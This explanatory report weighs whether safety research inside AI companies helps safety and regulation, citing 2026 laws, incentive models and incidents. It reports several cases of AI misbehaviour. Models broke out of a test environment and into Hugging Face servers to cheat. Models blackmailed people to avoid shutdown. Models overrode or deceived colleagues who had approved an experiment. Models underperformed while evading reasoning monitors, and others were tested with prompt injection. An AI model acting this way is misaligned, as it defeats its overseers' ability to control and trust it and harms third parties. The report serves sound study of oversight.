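# Does Safety Research Inside AI Companies Help or Undermine Safety and Regulation?

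## What the dispute is about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and plan a laboratory experiment. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so New York's new law defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

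AI companies do much of the research on making their own models safe. Corporate safety research is the work that an AI developer does or directs to find, measure or reduce the dangers of its models. Access is one reason for doing this research inside the companies. Researchers there can use stronger models, more computing power and more internal information than outsiders can, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Supporters say corporate safety research protects the public and gives lawmakers knowledge they would otherwise lack. Critics say it speeds up AI development, leaves the companies in control of the evidence and weakens the case for binding law.

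### What the research consists of

Most of the work falls under five headings.

- Alignment training shapes a model's behaviour so that it does what its developers and users intend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known technique, people compare answers that a model has given, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they preferred.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something harmful. In July 2026 OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. The test itself went wrong: as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* recounts, the models got out of their closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
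- Interpretability research examines the computation inside a model. A researcher might look for an internal pattern that appears when the model writes something false, then suppress the pattern and see whether the answer changes.
- Safeguards against misuse stop people from using a dangerous capability that a model already has. A developer can, for instance, run a second model that reads every request and blocks those that seek help with a biological weapon.
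- Monitoring means watching what models do, in tests and in use, and searching the records afterwards. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic went back through more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

These headings describe the work's intended purpose, but its effects may differ. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model both easier to control and a better product. 80,000 Hours describes it as an alignment technique that has arguably sped up the whole field.

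Safety frameworks and system cards come up constantly in the debate. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. It makes conditional commitments, such as putting certain protections in place before release if tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a weapon. Anthropic published its "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within the following year. 80,000 Hours judges that Anthropic's policy appears to have influenced them. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.

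Both documents began as voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces. Binding regulation means rules set by law that a public body can enforce. Some of these commitments are starting to become law. New York will require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York will also require a transparency report with each new frontier model, which developers can provide by including the required information in the model's system card, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But each company still writes its own framework, so it decides much of what it can later be fined for breaking.

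### Two questions that can have different answers

People who argue about corporate safety research are often arguing about different questions. Some are asking whether the research makes AI systems safer, and others whether it helps or hinders regulation. Research that makes systems safer could still do either to regulation.

Suppose a company develops a test that reliably shows whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The company uses it to find and fix a problem before release, which makes the public safer. A legislature is considering a bill that would make independent testing compulsory. The company cites its test as proof that it is already managing the risk, and enough legislators agree that the bill fails. When voluntary action by companies lowers the demand for binding regulation in this way, economists and political scientists call it crowding out.

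Companies can cite the immaturity of safety research, as well as its success, to argue for lighter regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, quote the response of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to a California safety bill in 2024. He wrote that the "nascency" of the science of AI evaluation "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". He may have been right, since a law that locks in a bad test could do harm. But the argument is awkward coming from an AI company, because the companies do much of the work that determines when the science counts as mature.

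An incident can also harm safety but increase regulatory scrutiny, as the escape from OpenAI's test environment did. The European Commission judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures inadequate and asked both companies for detailed information about their incidents, according to a Euronews report cited by Hardwareluxx.

### Compared with what?

The research helps if it makes things better than they would otherwise be, but people have different alternatives in mind.

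Safety research inside AI companies looks best when compared with no safety research at all. If the companies would build the same models anyway, almost any technique that works is a gain. But without that research, a company that could not make its models follow instructions would have a hard time selling them, and might raise less money and build more slowly. Legislators would have less technical evidence to draw on, but they would also hear fewer assurances about safety.

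A harder comparison is with the same researchers working at a university, a nonprofit or a government institute. The research then counts in the companies' favour only to the extent that doing it inside makes it better. Researchers inside have better access to models and computing power, while those outside have more independence. But one person's refusal of a company job changes little inside the company if an equally good researcher takes it instead. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak, because a job offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person in line.

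The remaining comparison keeps the research inside companies and adds binding rules. Company scientists would run the same tests, but a public body could demand the results and stop a release. Someone who makes this comparison can think highly of the research and still object to the lack of supervision. The comparison also connects the two questions. Nobody has to choose between voluntary work and binding rules if they can coexist, but if the voluntary work makes the rules less likely, it has a drawback that a study of the techniques alone would miss.

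Anthropic defends itself with a different comparison, between the world as it is and one in which the company did not exist. Lawfare quotes the company's description of its strategy as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. This comparison covers everything the company does, including the work that makes its models more capable. The bet also depends heavily on the assumption that powerful AI is coming regardless, and it gets worse to the extent that Anthropic's presence makes its rivals move faster.

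### The main positions

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the companies' case. It describes a "Race to the Top", Anthropic's name for the claim that one company's good practice pushes its rivals to match it. Amodei argues that other developers can adopt safety techniques once they are published, that responsible practices attract talented staff whom competitors also want, and that published risk analyses improve public oversight. His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, bases his objection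 on this concession. He believes that Anthropic's "top" is still badly inadequate, so a race towards it does little to make up for a faster race towards superintelligence.

Companies can defend their own safety research and still support regulation. In its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argued that transparency requirements were no longer enough and called for a larger government role. Amodei's November essay goes further and outlines legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his proposals include independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor.

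Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that self-regulation is not enough. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he says AI companies should make decisions in the public interest. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, was blunter, telling Amodei after the November essay that blog posts are nice but "Laws are better." Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, which is far more than most critics of self-regulation ask for.

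Yew and Judge, of Brown University and the University of California, Berkeley, argue that safety techniques also serve to influence law. They start from a 2003 analysis by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who distinguished two ways a company can reduce the burden of law, by avoiding existing rules or by changing future ones. Wu thought of the second mainly as lobbying, and Yew and Judge add technology as another means. In their view, evaluations establish the industry as the technical authority and lend legitimacy to self-governance, while alignment techniques make it less clear who is liable when something goes wrong. They say explicitly that they are not claiming the techniques fail to protect people. Evidence that a technique works therefore doesn't refute their argument, and a reader could accept both their analysis and much of Amodei's.

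Others advise researchers directly not to join the companies. They argue that the companies' main output is faster progress towards systems nobody knows how to control, and that most safety work done there enables or excuses that progress. On this view, a researcher who wants to reduce the danger should go into policy or an independent organisation. The argument compares what researchers do inside the companies with what the same people could do elsewhere, so it would hold even if some company research were excellent.

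80,000 Hours says the answer depends on the role and the company. It thinks most jobs at a frontier company mainly accelerate AI, but that jobs in alignment, security or safety policy can reduce risk even when the employer as a whole increases it. It guesses that much alignment research is beneficial on balance even where it also speeds up the field, and calls this view very controversial. Its guide draws on three surveys of people its authors regard as experts. The guide was last substantially updated in August 2024, before the incidents of 2026 and the laws now in place.

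### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act already binds AI companies. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones, including evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reporting. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers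 from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After an expert meeting on 9 October, the office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models still in testing; a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery took effect on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), but it does not change the duties for general-purpose models.

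In the United States, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended this spring to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits. To prepare for enforcement, New York opened a registration portal for developers on 10 November, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports, and its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit a week later.

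Congress has passed no comparable federal statute. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The main dispute over the pending FRONTIER Act is about federal preemption, in which a federal law bars states from making their own rules on a matter. The bill as introduced in July would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to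 the changes and that she may proceed without him once Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

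## What the research does for the safety of the companies' own models

The new laws mostly require AI companies to test their models, publish their plans and report incidents. The companies' own researchers still have to make the models behave better. They usually start by finding that a model misbehaves in a certain situation, then work out why and try several remedies. The company builds the best remedy into its next model, and if it publishes the method, other companies can copy it.

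### How Anthropic dealt with blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including Claude 4, its newest family of models at the time, sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional workplace scenarios. In one scenario, a model read that it was about to be shut down and found emails showing that the employee responsible was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him.

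Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic looked for the cause of the behaviour in order to fix it. They considered two possible causes, that safety training was accidentally rewarding the behaviour or that it was a side effect of training for other skills. They settled on a third, a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user, whereas in the scenario the model was acting on its own with tools such as email. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. One piece of evidence is that the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

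The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which it behaved well in situations similar to the tests. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples to include the model's ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

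A different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, did just as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. Because these examples look nothing like the test, the improvement is better evidence that the model learned something general. The model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour.

Anthropic has used these techniques on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original tests. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also had a blackmail rate near zero, but Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the test. In situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, a difference the blackmail scores didn't show. Other things changed between the two models, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

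Anthropic made these measurements itself. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), was written with a researcher from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The follow-up found new failures. In one scenario, a model working at an AI company objects to an experiment that its human colleagues have approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. The five Claude models in the comparison never hid what they did, but each openly overrode its colleagues in 2 to 13 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but the results show that fixing blackmail left related problems in place.

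### What inside access adds

Outsiders can sometimes find a model's failures on their own. Anthropic found the blackmail behaviour in its competitors' models too, without seeing how they had been trained. But Anthropic assessed its own model, Claude 4, during training, so it could look for problems before the public had the model.

Inside access matters more when researchers look for the cause of a problem. An outsider could have seen that Claude 4 resorted to blackmail, but would have had trouble discovering that its safety training contained almost no examples of tool use. Anthropic's researchers could also go back to an earlier version of a model, change the training data and train it again. Only the company can then put a remedy into the product.

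Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, and could read the model's written reasoning on two of them. It had no access to the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare some of Astra's results with those of an older model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

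Developing a remedy may require less access than the other steps. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner worked mainly on small models that anyone can download. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each method they tried, the agents trained a model for about half an hour on a single graphics processor.

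The study measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks for each failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept another benchmark secret from them. The researchers also threw out any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on a few tests of general ability.

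The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. All ten also improved the secret benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents aimed at only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The agents beat 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which the humans had proposed methods, but the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the result look better than it is.

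Anthropic then tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which outsiders could not have used and which had not yet been through most of its safety training. Within 60 hours, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic calls these results early positive signals and lists several limits. For instance, it did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and a monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of the research agents' transcripts. Anthropic ran the study itself, but it released the software, so others can repeat the work on small models.

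### The incidents of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during safety research. OpenAI was running ExploitGym partly to decide what safeguards its models would need before release, and it ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents apparently broke in to look for answers to the test.

OpenAI already had tools that could have helped. It used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning during many of its training runs and most of its employees' work with coding agents, but it had not switched them on for these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because it is based on a newer system whose monitors OpenAI had improved using what it learned from the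 incident. OpenAI also found that its normal product set-up, including the standing instructions it gives a model, can make this kind of attack more than 100 times rarer.

People missed warnings too. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

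So the main problem was that OpenAI did not use what it had, but its training had also gone wrong. In a training run that contributed to the model most responsible for the attack, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and some earned rewards for it. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in July. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack were among those 198.

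Anthropic's remedy for blackmail might not have prevented this. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. A company can teach a model good principles in one part of its training and undermine them in another.

OpenAI learned a great deal from the records, which gives some support to the argument that the tests did their job by revealing a dangerous tendency before release. But it is hard to give the tests much credit for exposing the danger, because Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

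Anthropic's case gives this defence more support. Anthropic might never have found its three intrusions if it had not kept good records of its old tests and reviewed them, though it reviewed them only after the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also paused some training. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation.

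### Was the next model safer?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after disclosing its part in the attack, and said the new model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main evidence includes a test in which the models do simulated office tasks involving email, web browsing and sales software. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI counted how often each model did something harmful that the user had not intended.

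It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

| Outcome | Confirmation policy | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | No | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome | Yes | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | No | 38.0% | 6.8% |
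| Unauthorised transactions | Yes | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Sending data where it should not go | No | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Sending data where it should not go | Yes | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive actions | No | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The fall from 18.8% to 3.4% is a fair measure of how much the model itself improved. Under the default settings, though, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. That is still a substantial gain, but telling the older model when to ask permission had already removed much of the danger. OpenAI measured all of this itself, and the outside evaluators whose work appears in the system card tested other things.

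OpenAI developed another test in direct response to the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely difficult security tasks and planted a tempting target outside the assignment that they could attack to cheat. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt to cheat in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of this test. On the launch page, OpenAI cites a similar result, 48% against 0%, as evidence that users can delegate work "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". OpenAI is more careful in the system card, which notes that the test involved only two planted targets and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

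UK AISI's results show why the caution is needed. It also gave Astra difficult security challenges, in a fully simulated environment with apparent access to the internet. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%). When the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra scored zero on OpenAI's test for much the same tendency.

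Outside testing was more encouraging about attacks by third parties. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in trying to break AI systems, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages or files could make a model do something harmful. With 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers had an estimated success rate of 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. This result is easier to apply to the real world than most of the others, because a real attacker would do much the same thing as the tester.

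### Written reasoning as a warning system

Astra was also harder to monitor. Models like Astra write out a chain of thought before they act, and a second model can read that reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was often shorter than Sol's and left out evidence that a monitor would need. Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems to solve along with a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of moderate length, Astra kept to the rule 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model that can control its reasoning on request might also be able to hide a plan from a monitor.

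The worst results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. Monitors did much better when they could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning, and in one sabotage test a sensitive monitor with access to both caught nearly all of the sabotage. But the system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to give the sabotage the most urgent rating, which calls in the security team.

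OpenAI has not found the cause, but it is fairly confident that it did not directly train the model to write innocent-looking reasoning. According to the AI news outlet Transformer, the company wrote that if the model did try to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer also reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is very worried that Astra is already doing this on safety-related tasks.

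In this case, company research exposed a problem that outsiders would have struggled to measure, but it did not solve the problem. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying its alignment tests gave it enough confidence to do so.

But at least one of those tests depended on reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and let each model take the next turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. OpenAI says it identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor could have missed more of its failures, which would explain some of the drop. Nobody can tell from the published figures how large any such effect is.

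### From a lower failure rate to a safer public

A model may also behave differently because it has recognised a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and the simplest way to look for it is to count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed so much awareness and there was so little time for testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that another outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a different frontier model for a similar reason.

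*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of this worry. Suppose one model always behaves well, and another behaves well only when something suggests a test, such as an oddly worded prompt or some other regularity that real work lacks. If every test contains such a clue, the two models give the same answers, and more tests of the same kind will not tell them apart. The argument does not show that any real model is of the second kind, only that good behaviour in tests cannot rule it out.

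Making tests more realistic helps. OpenAI replayed coding tasks from real work, and when a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, which is somewhat reassuring.

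Some tests may never be realistic enough. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes jobs that nobody has yet given to a model. A model given such a job therefore has good reason to suspect a test. Researchers can also try to make a model act as though it were in ordinary use by changing its internal activity, and one group has reported some success. This method requires the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which is another reason inside access is valuable.

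Evaluation awareness can make a model look more dangerous as well as safer. In UK AISI's security test, Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only targets it has correctly identified as fake, the test overstates the danger. UK AISI is not ready to assume that Astra is so selective, because in earlier incidents models from other companies had wrongly described real environments as simulated and then gone beyond their assigned tasks.

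Even with a perfectly accurate failure rate, the number of failures depends on how much people use the model. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra's rate of serious flags was a little under half of Sol's. If people gave Astra slightly more than twice as many tasks as they gave Sol, the number of serious failures would be the same. A better-behaved model is likely to attract more use, and users may trust it with more important work.

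Each failure can also do more damage as models become more capable. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed in its highest risk category for cyberattacks, so a lapse by Astra could do more harm than one by its predecessor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discusses the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and thinks that more capable agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. He argues that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can catch up.

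The public also uses models from more than one company. Kutasov and colleagues hope that other developers can use techniques like theirs, but warn that different models may respond differently and that undocumented details may matter. A company that copies the method would have to repeat the tests on its own models.

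## What companies gain from safety research, and how it can speed up development

Anthropic paid for its work on blackmail and then published the method, so its competitors can use it without paying. Whether companies keep doing research like this, and do enough of it, depends partly on how much of the benefit they get themselves.

### What comes back to the company

The most direct benefit of safety research is a product that people can use. Few businesses will give an AI agent access to their bank account if it sometimes makes payments nobody asked for, so OpenAI had good commercial reasons to reduce the unauthorised transactions it measured in GPT-5.6 Sol. A record of few failures also wins the trust of customers who don't read system cards. Safety work attracts researchers who care about it, and the best of them can choose where they work. It also makes lawsuits and fines less likely,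 and gives a company some influence with legislators, who often consult the people who know a technology best when deciding how to regulate it.

Other benefits go to people who pay the company nothing. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would not be the company's customers, and the company can't charge everyone its safeguards protect. It also can't charge rivals for copying a technique it has published. A company that avoids a disaster protects its rivals' reputations too, since the public may not distinguish carefully between AI developers.

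One would therefore expect companies to spend most readily on failures that their customers notice, and less readily on dangers to strangers.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose a company spends s billion dollars on safety, and the probability of a serious accident is

p(s) = 0.1 × e^(−0.5s)

With no safety spending, the probability of an accident is 10%. Each extra $1 billion removes about 39% of the remaining risk, so the first billion reduces it the most. An accident would cause $100 billion of harm, and the company would bear 30% of it through lawsuits, fines and lost sales.

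The company wants to minimise its spending plus its own share of the expected harm:

s + 0.3 × 100 × p(s) = s + 3e^(−0.5s)

The company stops spending on safety when another dollar of safety work would save it less than a dollar. That happens at s = 2 ln 1.5, or about $0.8 billion, and leaves a risk of about 6.7%. Someone who counted all of the harm would minimise s + 10e^(−0.5s), spending 2 ln 5, or about $3.2 billion, and reducing the risk to 2%.

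Liability law can change the company's choice by making it pay for more of the harm.

| Share of harm the company bears | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Spending plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | 10.0% | $10.0 billion |
| 30% | $0.8 billion | 6.7% | $7.5 billion |
| 50% | $1.8 billion | 4.0% | $5.8 billion |
| 100% | $3.2 billion | 2.0% | $5.2 billion |

Raising the share from 30% to 50% achieves nearly three-quarters of the possible improvement, so liability can help even if it doesn't cover all of the harm. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If this one were worth $50 billion, it would never expect to bear more than half of the harm, however strict the law. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation, but he thinks liability is not enough without regulation.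 Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

A legislature could also require the company to spend $3.2 billion. The company's own expected costs would rise by about $1.0 billion, while everyone else's expected losses would fall by about $3.3 billion, so the company would have a reason to oppose a rule that is good on balance. The company could also easily satisfy the rule by spending the money on something visible that does little. A rule that capped the risk at 2% would avoid this, but someone would have to measure the risk, which Apollo Research could not do with much confidence in its three days with Astra.

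The gap grows when other companies can reuse the research. If a second, equally dangerous company could adopt it for free, the ideal spending would rise to about $4.6 billion. But the first company would still spend $0.8 billion, because it gains nothing when its rival has fewer accidents.

Commercial returns give a company more reason to spend on safety. If every dollar of safety work also brought in 50 cents of extra profit, the company would spend about $2.2 billion and the risk would fall to 3.3%, the same as if it bore 60% of the harm. This only helps with research that customers, recruits or investors reward.

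### What the rest of the market changes

AI developers sell their models to other businesses, which build products on them and may do safety work of their own. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement mathematically, with one provider selling access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee, decides how much further training to do with its own data, and chooses how much to sell. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the whole cost. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

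One might expect everybody in this market to spend too little on safety. But Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. When one agency cuts its costs, the ratio of its own gain to the whole industry's gain is

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

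where m is the number of agencies and γ measures how similar their services are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five agencies and γ = 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3, so more than half of what the agency gains comes out of its rivals' profits.

The provider, however, may well spend too little on safety training. The training helps every agency, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through higher fees. Suppose it charges by subscription, captures half of the benefit, and needs four times as much training data to double the effect on an agency's chatbot. It then collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, according to Tsoy's formulas.

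This shortfall may not make the chatbots any less safe. As long as the agencies do some training themselves, they make up whatever the provider leaves out, and the final level of safety is the same. The shortfall is still wasteful, because each agency pays separately for work the provider could have done once.

Tsoy considers two kinds of regulation, a minimum standard for the agencies' chatbots and an audit of the provider's model. In his analysis, neither lowers safety, and a standard stricter than what the market already delivers raises it. Very strict rules cut profits, which could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. If the law moves some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider passes the cost on through its fees, and nobody's investment changes.

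These results are a poor guide to the dangers that worry most critics of AI companies. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful. The agencies in his analysis care about accidents because accidents cost them money, so the analysis fits a chatbot that embarrasses its owner much better than one that helps someone make a biological weapon.

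Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a less reassuring result about regulation in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, the developer of a general-purpose system sets its initial level of safety, and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use can raise that level. The two share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. The table shows what their formulas give in a simple case where both have the same costs and split the revenue equally.

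| Legal minimum | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist only | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.40 lowers final safety, even though the market already reaches 0.50 without it. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 regardless, so it stops investing, leaves all the work to the specialist, and makes more money. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the version of their model where only safety matters, some weak rule of this kind backfires for every way of sharing the revenue that leaves both players something.

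Rules for both players work much better. Each wants the other to invest more, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so unless the law backs it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Tsoy finds no backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its treatment of competition and bargaining. Both papers are theoretical, so neither settles how real developers would respond. The laws in California and New York at least avoid the arrangement that backfires in the earlier model, because they impose duties on the developers of frontier models.

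### The race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" is in effect a claim that a company can capture more of the benefit of its safety research than one might think, and that its rivals then have to follow. He describes market-like forces that push rivals to do so. Recruits contribute through what they tell the companies they turned down, and he says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but thinks people underestimate the opposite force because it works quietly and through many separate decisions.

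When a company publishes a cheap technique, other companies can adopt it because it is useful, without any pressure. Recruits and customers can press companies to adopt even expensive practices, but only if they know about them. A candidate can find out whether a company publishes risk reports, but it is much harder to learn whether the staff on call at night stop a test when a security tool raises an alert.

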